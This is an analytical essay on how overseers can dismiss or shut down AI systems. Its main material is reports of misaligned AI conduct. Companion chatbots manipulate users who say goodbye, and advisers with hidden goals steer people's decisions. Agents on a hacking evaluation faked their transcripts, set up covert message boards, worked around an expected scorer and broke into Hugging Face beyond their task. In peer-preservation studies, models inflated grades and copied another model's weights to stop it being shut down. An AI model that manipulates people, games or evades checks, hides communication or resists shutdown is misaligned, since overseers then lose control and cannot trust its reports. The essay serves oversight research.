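Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many of these chatbots try to stop users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) used GPT-4o to write the user's side of short chats on six such apps, then ended each chat with a farewell, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies to these farewells were manipulative, ranging from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave none.

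The researchers then tested whether these replies work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and randomly varied its reply to the goodbye.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages from the user | Further time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| "I exist solely for you", and a plea not to leave | 0.93 | 42 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
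| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |

Of the five tactics, curiosity worked best and the needy plea worked worst, even though the plea is closest to what people imagine an AI would say when it is about to be shut down. If the same is true of dismissal, the finance director should worry less about an agent that begs than about one that tells her, just before she stops it, that it has noticed a second suspicious payment.

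But these people were leaving a chat, not shutting down a system, and they stayed less than two minutes. In a sample of the conversations that continued, about three quarters of the users said again that they were leaving. Many replied only to be polite, including one who reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough".

The apps' owners also have their own motive to keep users longer, since most of them earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases in the app. De Freitas and colleagues could observe what the chatbots wrote but not whether a designer had asked for it.

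### Shaping the advice and the reports

An overseer who ignores all pleas may still rely on the system for information. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to make decisions with the help of an AI adviser. Participants chose between two job candidates, picked an investment fund and a business strategy, and decided which files a coding agent could open. In half of each person's decisions, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired.

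In 65.4 percent of cases, people made the choice the dishonest adviser was steering them toward. Some might have made that choice anyway, so the adviser's influence was probably smaller than this figure suggests. When a second model read the conversation and privately warned the user about manipulation, the rate fell to 30.4 percent. The second model was weaker than the adviser and couldn't block its messages. The warnings also reduced honest advisers' success rate by 8.6 percentage points.

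None of these decisions was about shutdown. The hiring decision is the most like a dismissal, because both require judging a worker from a description. The warnings helped least in hiring, where they lowered the dishonest adviser's success by 19 points, a drop that could be due to chance. In the other three decisions, they lowered it by 38 to 45 points. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, reports a more relevant study, in which chatbots deceived users who asked them to delete another model.

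Overseers can protect themselves by checking a system's reports against the original records. Suppose the payments agent handles 10,000 payments a month and reports 10 errors when there were 200. An auditor who checks the records for 150 randomly chosen payments will find two or more errors about 80 percent of the time. If the report were accurate, this would happen only about 1 percent of the time.

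A company could audit a human accountant in the same way, but much of her work happens in phone calls and in her head. Software can log every message an agent reads and every action it takes. The audit works only if the agent can't edit the log and the auditor can recognise an error. A log can run to millions of words, so the company may be tempted to have an AI system summarise it. If the agent being investigated writes that summary, the company is again relying on the agent's account of its own work.

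### The retirement of GPT-4o

Users of GPT-4o have put more pressure on OpenAI over the model's retirement than any experiment could. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from the menu for most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch.

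Users protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, according to Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), or in less than 24 hours, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026). Only paying subscribers got it back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

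Lai studied 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts over nine days that August. About 27 percent expressed an attachment to the model, for example as a friend, and about 13 percent described depending on it for work. One user had lost the model as a partner in a "creative business" without notice. Many users also resented having no choice, and the most direct complaints about this help explain how private grief turned into a protest about users' rights. Lai acknowledges that posts collected afterwards can't prove that the lack of choice caused the protest.

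OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It had since given newer models more personality and settings for tone. Most people had moved to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That percentage is hard to interpret because OpenAI gave no absolute number and didn't say whether the percentage was of all users or only of the subscribers who could select the model. For every 100 million users, 0.1 percent would be 100,000 people. A second petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, objected that these few users were a dedicated community of paying customers.

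The protest was larger the second time. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026, and activity peaked around the February retirement. The main petition had 21,900 signatures a few days later, according to GovTech, while the second petition had 1,196. But the posts came from only 6,270 accounts, about ten each. Thousands of people were very upset, and a far larger number must have switched models without complaint.

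Wu, an independent researcher, had GPT-4o mini sort the posts by subject, so the shares are approximate. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 percent mentioned trust or a relationship with it, 29 percent users' rights and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent. These users wanted to keep the model rather than get help moving to another, and only 2 percent of all the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about finding an alternative.

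OpenAI went ahead anyway, so the size of the protest doesn't explain why the second attempt succeeded when the first had failed. In August OpenAI had surprised people. By February it had models that it thought could replace GPT-4o, and it gave about two weeks' notice. The Pentagon also had to find replacements before it could stop using Claude. In both cases the overseer's need for a substitute mattered more than how much people objected.

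The retirement was only partial. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, developers could still use the model through the API, which lets their own software send it requests. But four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the version that had followed ChatGPT's updates most closely. The latest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, according to Wu, so a user who had grown attached to the model in 2025 could not get exactly the same model back.

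The users won their six months even though OpenAI had reservations about GPT-4o. In April 2025 it had withdrawn an update that made the model too flattering, and it listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. A company that found a more serious fault would have more reason to refuse to keep the model available. But it would face the same pressure from customers, who might not believe the fault existed or might like the model because of it.

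### Attachment and intended persuasion

GPT-4o may have won over its defenders without trying to. It was warm towards users long before anyone planned to retire it, and people who talk to a warm, attentive chatbot every day may come to depend on it. Wu and Lai analysed users' posts, not their private chats with GPT-4o, so neither can show whether it encouraged anyone to campaign.

Users can become attached to a product that nobody has threatened to shut down. According to research that Lai discusses, when the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users described the change as their companion's death, even though the app was still running. A developer that trains its models to produce answers users like may end up with one that users refuse to give up, even if nobody intended this and the model had no such goal.

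Users' attachment to a model can still get in the way of dismissing it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how GPT models changed between generations, cites a researcher who warned that a model built for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement. The researcher treated the attachment itself as a safety concern. An overseer who wants to withdraw such a model will get the same angry letters whether or not the model asked users to write them.

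Overseers need to know why users are defending a model, because the remedies differ. If users are attached to a sound model, its developer can give them more notice, copy its tone in the next model and let them take their conversations with them. If the model is recruiting users to protect itself, overseers have reason to dismiss it sooner, and a successor with a warmer tone would not solve the problem.

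A replay can help to tell these apart. Overseers could give a model the same user's messages in three versions:

- It has no news about its retirement.
- It knows that it will be retired, and the user has no influence over the decision.
- It knows that it will be retired, and the user writes a column that the developer's executives read.

If the model is equally affectionate in all three, its warmth is probably just its usual style. But if it suggests complaining to the developer in 1 percent of the first conversations, 3 percent of the second and 40 percent of the third, it is hard to believe that it is only being friendly. It might still be playing a part in a story rather than pursuing a goal of its own, but overseers should object to it recruiting columnists in either case.

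An employer could hardly run this test on a popular teacher whose pupils' parents had started a petition. The employer would have to guess whether she had encouraged them to do it.

### Deciding without a hearing

An AI system has no right to a hearing, so the simplest way to avoid being persuaded by one is not to talk to it. The finance director can read the logs, watch a replay of the payment and decide without reading the agent's defence, however persuasive it might be.

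She may lose useful information this way. Perhaps the finance manager told the agent by phone that he had checked the supplier, and the call is missing from the log. A compromise is to send the agent written questions and have someone else check the answers. That person passes on only the claims that the evidence supports, in their own words. She can then still learn about the phone call, without being exposed to the agent's charm or having to read most of what it wrote.

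The agent may persuade the checker instead of the director, but checking whether a call took place leaves less room for error than deciding whether the agent deserves another chance.

Decision-makers who ignore the system can still face pressure from its users. If OpenAI's executives had refused to exchange a single message with GPT-4o, they would still have received its users' posts. Overseers can limit the system's recruitment of supporters by not telling it about its dismissal until the dismissal is complete. This is practical for an agent with one employer but difficult for a public model, because customers need notice and any instance that can search the web may find the announcement.

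### Asking more than one reviewer

Overseers can also share the decision among several people, hoping that the system won't persuade them all. Whether this works depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose a faulty system has a 30 percent chance of persuading each reviewer to keep it, and the majority decides. With three reviewers whose errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6 percent. If the system uses one argument that persuades either all of them or none, the chance of a wrong decision stays at 30 percent, however many reviewers there are.

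| Reviewers | Wrong decisions if errors are independent | Wrong decisions if one argument sways everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 30% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 30% |
| 9 | 9.9% | 30% |

The true error rate is probably between the two columns. If cases were split evenly between the two kinds, three reviewers would be wrong 25.8 percent of the time, a small improvement for the cost of two extra salaries.

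Choosing reviewers from different backgrounds may not make their errors independent. Hackenburg and colleagues divided people by demographics, politics and psychology into 49 overlapping groups, and the AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of them. This suggests that no obvious type of person is immune, though it doesn't prove that the same argument fools everyone at once.

Giving the reviewers different evidence is more promising. One could read only the logs, another could study replays, and a third could read the system's defence. A clever argument in the defence would then reach only the third reviewer. A false log entry could still mislead the first two if the replays started from the same bad records.

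Adding reviewers makes a majority decision worse if each reviewer is wrong more often than right. If three people independently followed a dishonest adviser 65.4 percent of the time, as in the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, the majority would follow it 72 percent of the time. With the warnings, each person would follow it 30.4 percent of the time and the majority 22 percent. Overseers who can take only one precaution should therefore make each reviewer harder to fool rather than hire more.

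They could also require all three reviewers to agree before a suspect system stays in use. If the reviewers' errors are independent, a faulty system would then stay in use only 2.7 percent of the time. But if each reviewer wrongly votes against a sound system 10 percent of the time, the rule will remove a sound system 27 percent of the time. The rule suits a system that could do great harm and is easy to replace, but it would be a poor choice for an ordinary payments office.

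### Trying out the arguments first

Overseers can collect an AI system's arguments and test them on other people before anyone with the authority to dismiss it sees them, whereas an employee makes her case once, to people who must judge it on the spot.

The best trial uses agents that the overseers already know to be sound or faulty. They could have the model defend a sound agent to 100 people, and an agent with a planted fault to another 100. If 70 people decide to keep the sound agent and 68 the faulty one, the arguments persuade people whether or not the agent is sound, and overseers should give them little weight. If 70 keep the sound agent and only 15 the faulty one, the arguments may contain real information.

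This works only if the model argues in the trial as it would in its own case. A model that recognises that it is in a trial might argue badly on purpose when it defends the faulty agent, so that people learn to trust its arguments. The trial would also cost more than most companies will spend on one agent, but a developer could run it once for a model with thousands of customers.

Overseers can also reset the system between hearings, so that it cannot use information from the first one. If the director responded better to talk of loyalty than to talk of replacement costs, a human employee would remember, but a fresh instance would have that information only if someone gave it the transcript.

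The reset may help them less than it seems, because most of an AI system's skill at persuasion comes from its weights, which a reset doesn't change. When Wachowiak and colleagues gave the dishonest adviser a profile of the user's personality and experience, it did not do significantly better, though the study was too small to rule out a benefit. The coached debaters had scored transcripts of their own conversations and also barely improved.

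The director also remembers the first hearing, even if the agent doesn't. If the agent persuaded her on Monday, a fresh instance on Tuesday starts with a sympathetic judge. A second hearing therefore needs a different judge, whom the director should not brief.

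## Many instances at once

The finance director had one payments agent to dismiss. Suppose instead that a software company runs 1,000 instances of that agent, one for each customer, and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of making a serious mistake on any given day. The mistakes may be easier or harder to deal with, depending on whether they happen separately or together.

### Independent and shared failures

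If 1,000 instances each have a 0.1 percent chance of failing on a given day, and failures are independent, at least one fails on about 63 percent of days. More than five fail on about one day in 1,700. The company can shut down the instances that failed and leave the others running.

All instances of an AI system have the same weights, so an input that fools one will probably fool the others. If 1,000 customers use the same agent to pay invoices, a fraudster might find wording that makes it pay any invoice, and send it to all of them on the same morning. If this has a 0.1 percent chance of happening on any given day and nothing else goes wrong, all 1,000 instances will fail on about one day in 1,000, and none will fail on the other days.

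| Cause of failures | Chance of any failure in a day | Chance that all 1,000 fail | Average failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 63% | Practically zero | 1 |
| Half independent, half shared | 39% | 0.05% | 1 |
| One shared trigger | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |

The average is the same in every row, but the company faces a different problem in each. If the instances make mistakes independently, the company sees evidence on most days and can dismiss one instance at a time. If the mistakes share a trigger, it might go almost three years without a failure and then have 1,000 in one morning, with no sound instance left to take over the work.

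A firm with 1,000 human accountants is closer to the first row because they trained in different places and have different habits, though a misleading manual could still fool them all. Once somebody knows what triggers a shared fault, they can easily confirm it by testing one copy. Shulman's employers relied on this when they vetted a few copies and trusted the rest.

The software company could also run two different models, with 500 instances of each. If each model has its own trigger, the chance of a failure on any day doubles to 0.2 percent, but usually only half the service fails. Both halves would fail together once in a million days. That figure is optimistic, because the same invoice may trigger both models if they were trained on much the same text.

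### Stopping every instance

A developer that hosts its own model can shut down every instance with one decision, as Anthropic did when it disabled Fable 5 for all its customers on the day of the government's order. Dismissing 1,000 accountants would take 1,000 letters, and some of the accountants would appeal. But 1,000 customers would lose the payments agent at once, including those whose own instance had done nothing wrong, so the developer may well hesitate longer than the finance director would over one agent.

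Instead of stopping the agents entirely, the provider could remove their power to make payments and let them prepare payments for a person to approve. If 1,000 agents, one per customer, each prepare 50 payments a day and each check takes a minute, the checks take about 833 hours a day in total, but only 50 minutes for each customer.

The company could also stop the instances in batches as replacements become ready. This suits a fault like sloppy bookkeeping, but it is riskier if the instances can communicate, because the first ones stopped may alert the others.

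### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, instances of two OpenAI models communicated in this way for days, and hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face. The fullest account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research also published. METR measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood studies how to control them. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI.

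Starting on 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use a specific flaw in a program to retrieve a secret code. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but it had also switched off safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They all downloaded software from the same internal service, and on 8 July some of them found they could leave each other messages there in folder names. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one wrote in its reasoning.

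About 1,200 agents used the main board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without doing the tasks. But after reading the research paper that describes ExploitGym, they concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject codes obtained this way. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the codes. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get past the check they expected, for example by replacing the programs they had to attack with easier ones or by faking their own records.

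These schemes led to the attack on Hugging Face, as the agents sought clues about the scorer in its files. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them. By 12 July agents had gained administrator access to parts of the company's systems and copied private data.

Over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task. METR describes one agent that called the attack malicious and did not join. An AI classifier sorted the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as interested in helping the other agents, though METR did not check these labels closely.

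The agents also divided up the work. One with a large budget of computing time assigned tasks to hundreds of others, and as it became less active, other coordinators took over much of its role. Overseers would probably have achieved little by shutting down only the busiest coordinator. Ending an instance also does not stop the scripts it has left running. Some agents near the end of their budgets left scripts that sent the board information about the scorer after the agents had stopped.

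### How long it took to stop them

The first message between agents dates from 12 May, 69 days before OpenAI stopped the evaluations.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents; they advise that the run need not stop |
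| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI replaces the software service, which erases the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who did it |
| 19 July | A further alert reaches OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and stops the evaluations |

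Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not realise in early July how significant the messages were.

The attack had mostly died down before OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects some outside process ended them. A mistake or a routine shutdown may therefore have done more to slow the attack than any decision by OpenAI.

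Once OpenAI decided to act, it stopped the active evaluations quickly, but finding everything else took longer, even though OpenAI controlled the machines. On 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Three days later, staff reported that all work with the internal model family had stopped, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version, the last one known.

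OpenAI is building tools that can halt every evaluation of a given type at once. It has also extended automated monitoring of models' reasoning. If staff receive a severe alert and can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it developed the monitoring.

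### What investigators could reconstruct

METR's team had records that no investigator of a human conspiracy would get. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. They could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it, and they estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90 percent of the board's activity.

Most transcripts were missing small pieces, and some ended early. The agents had also used other channels. The transcripts did not show when each action happened, so the team had to estimate the times.

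About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked entries, where the record showed one command but the agent had run another. Every fake METR found was an obvious small test, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its own graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the two organizations are counting different things.

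The transcripts' length was a bigger obstacle than missing data, since many ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, all 1,300 transcripts would take someone reading 250 words a minute 65,000 hours, more than 30 years of full-time work. The team gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credit that OpenAI provided.

Sol was often unreliable. It missed data, invented differences between two datasets and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. It was also one of the two models under investigation. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis, but isn't confident that it would have caught any.

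The investigators couldn't replay the agents' decisions either, because OpenAI had locked away the internal model and said that its own researchers couldn't use it. This was a sensible way to make the dismissal last, but it removed the best way to find out why the agents acted as they did. A developer could keep one isolated copy for replays, though it might escape or be stolen.

OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. METR could not examine the earlier messages from training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report wanted a law requiring companies to accept outside investigations after serious incidents. METR thinks the inquiry set a strong precedent, but admits that while drafting the report it considered that a harsh one might discourage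 companies from inviting investigators again.

### Models that protect other models

An AI system that reviews another, as Sol did, may be unreliable for reasons beyond poor judgement. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter, Song and colleagues tested whether models would protect another model from shutdown. They gave each of eight models an ordinary office task and let it learn from files or stored memory that it had worked with the other model before. Doing the task honestly would lead to the other model's shutdown or the loss of its weights.

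| Task | Honest result | How the tested model could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the other model's financial results | The lowest grade, which triggers shutdown | Raise the grade |
| Score 20 of its answers | A failing score, which triggers shutdown | Raise the score or switch off the shutdown setting |
| Move recent files off an old server | Its weights stay behind because they are too old | Move the weights anyway |
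| Delete files from a server | Its weights disappear | Copy them to another server first |

All eight models protected the other model in some of these ways, at rates of up to 99 percent. They did so more often when the files described it as cooperative, but sometimes even when it was described as uncooperative. Song told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting anyone. Some models cheated when grading unless they believed people were watching.

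*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, mostly found the same pattern. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original researchers reran Gemini with their setup unchanged, they also got different results, perhaps because Google had altered the model. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to a model's future behavior.

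The replication also tested whether the behavior reflected loyalty among AI systems. Its researchers replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, they found no significant difference between protecting the human and protecting the AI, so the models may just be reluctant to harm a colleague. *I'm sorry HAL, I can't say that* (2026), a post on a Duke University website, suggests that models trained not to cause harm may treat deleting another model as harm, or that they may have learned human ideas about loyalty from their training text.

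The design is open to other objections. Companies rarely tell a reviewer that a colleague has a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 and will disappear after a bad grade, so a model may take this as a cue to act out a familiar kind of story, or may recognise that it is being tested. In several tasks, the researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to extract the scores. Neither group established why the models acted as they did, although in almost all the transcripts where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning acknowledged the conflict with the instructions and justified going ahead.

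Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes objected openly, refusing the task on the grounds that the shutdown was unethical. A refusal can delay a dismissal, but the overseer knows about it and can give the task to someone else.

By contrast, the agents in the Hugging Face incident shared their discoveries freely but also pressed one another to take part in experiments that could end the participant's run. One agent with a large remaining budget eventually agreed, reasoning that its chance of success was already slight: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." These agents put the group's cheating ahead of any one agent's survival. Their behavior is not reassuring, but it is poor evidence that instances will defend each other from shutdown.

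Overseers can avoid part of the problem by not telling an AI reviewer what its score will lead to, just as an examiner may mark papers without knowing who needs a pass. A separate program can then compare the score with the threshold. Overseers should also have people check a sample of the scores.

### Copies outside the developer's reach

In some of the tests, models saved weights by copying them to another server. Once a copy is on machines the developer doesn't control, the developer can no longer dismiss every instance of the model without outside help.

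Many developers publish their models' weights, including the developers of Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, two of the models in Potter and colleagues' study. If such a developer finds a serious fault, it can remove the download page, warn users and release a corrected version. These steps don't stop a copy already running on a hospital's server. If someone has trained that copy further and renamed it, its users may not know the warning applies to them.

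A customer that runs its own copy can still dismiss it without asking anyone, but overseers would find it harder to get rid of every copy. A regulator could order companies in its own country to stop using the model and ask cloud providers to refuse to run it, but it would have trouble finding private copies, and other countries might not cooperate. Users who like a model want it to stay available. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, its defenders could have kept running it themselves.

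Stolen weights cause the same problem, except that the thief has a reason to hide. A developer can slow theft by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it would take 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second but more than 11 days at a megabyte a second, which would give the developer more time to notice.

The limit has to cover every route out. OpenAI had blocked the ExploitGym agents' direct access to the internet, but they got out through the service that supplied their software. Afterward, OpenAI moved the internal model's weights to restricted storage and began changing the weights' encryption keys.

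Stolen weights are also useless without computers to run them. A terabyte of weights would fill the memory of 13 processors with 80 gigabytes each, and a criminal group could probably rent that many. Running thousands of instances would take far more processors and be harder to hide. Even if overseers can't delete every copy of the weights, they may be able to keep the number of instances small by watching who buys and rents large amounts of computing power.

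### Testing a group one copy at a time

Tests on single copies can reveal tendencies that every instance shares. A developer could give one copy an impossible task to see whether it cheats, then repeat the test thousands of times. Such tests would have been relevant to the Hugging Face incident, since 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board had not been solved by any model.

Tests of single instances are much worse at showing what a group will do than what one instance will do. Suppose each instance has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board. A hundred separate tests would reveal this behavior only 1 percent of the time, but in a run of 20,000 instances, at least one would start a board 86 percent of the time. The important question is then how many others join when they find it.

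Testers can measure this second rate by letting one copy discover a fake board with messages from supposed colleagues, some harmless and some proposing an attack, and counting how often it joins the attack. If testers had done this with OpenAI's internal model and found a rate near the 90 percent that METR observed, they would have had a strong reason not to run thousands of instances with a shared service. The agent might recognise the fake, though. A test with one copy also can't show what hundreds of agents would discover by pooling their work. METR judged that this included things that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have managed alone.

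The instructions and software around a model also matter. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task. Preliminary results suggest that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of OpenAI's coding product. That is a large improvement for a customer with one agent, but if the original rate were 5 percent, a hundredfold drop would still leave about 10 of 20,000 instances breaking into other systems, and one is enough to start a board.

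A developer could test whole groups instead, and OpenAI plans more evaluations of agents that interact. These tests would need strong isolation, because the Hugging Face break-in began in a test. Ordinary tests also carry some of this risk when a developer runs thousands at once, as the 3/*n* rule encourages. Running them in smaller batches that share no storage can reduce the risk.

### Monitoring thousands of instances

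Misconduct can be easier to detect when there are many instances. Suppose a probe checks 20,000 instances and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. If all are honest, it will raise about 200 flags, and chance will seldom shift that total by more than 30. If 1,200 are cheating together and the probe catches half of them, it will raise about 790. Even if it catches only 5 percent, which seems to be roughly the Apollo probe's detection rate for trained lies, it will raise about 250, still more than chance would usually produce.

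When misconduct is this common, an overseer could tell from the number of flags that something was wrong without knowing which flags were correct. But the count is misleading if the false alarms share a cause. A new batch of hacking tasks might set off the probe in thousands of honest instances at once, so overseers would need to compare the count with those from earlier runs of similar tasks.

Nobody has reported using a probe on a group like the one in July, but reading the agents' reasoning would have revealed a lot. At least 20 percent of the agents in METR's dataset discussed tampering with their transcripts, and they showed little interest in hiding these thoughts. They seem to have assumed that the scorer would look only at their actions. Agents that expected someone to read their reasoning might write less of it down.

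Cost is another limit. METR's analysis used about $300 of computing credit per transcript, or about $6 million for 20,000 instances at the same rate. Routine monitoring can be far cheaper because it only has to find something that justifies a pause, not explain everything that happened. The monitor needs to compare transcripts from different instances, because a strange folder name means little in one transcript, but the same naming pattern in 50 suggests that the agents are communicating.

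### Resetting one instance when others keep the record

Resetting an instance affects only its own memory, but the agents in July kept much of their information on the board. Technical faults sometimes returned an agent to an earlier state and wiped its recent memory, but its messages stayed on the board. Some agents began saving their notes there so they could recover them afterwards. If an overseer had reset one agent on purpose, that agent would have read the board and continued working.

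Agents could also pass their work to other agents. The agent that started the main board had little budget left, so it sent its findings to a new agent with the same task and far more time. The new agent then organised hundreds of others. An employee who leaves can also brief a successor, but this usually takes several days and leaves a good deal out.

Erasing the shared record isn't enough by itself either. OpenAI erased it on 6 July, when it replaced the software service, but agents were exchanging messages again within a day of the evaluations restarting. OpenAI found that some of its models had learned during training to communicate through improvised channels, and that training had rewarded them for it. Because the habit was in the weights, the new instances had it before they read any messages.

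Agents can also leave behind things that help a different model. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the software service and used them to regain administrator access. This did not require any of the earlier agents to be running.
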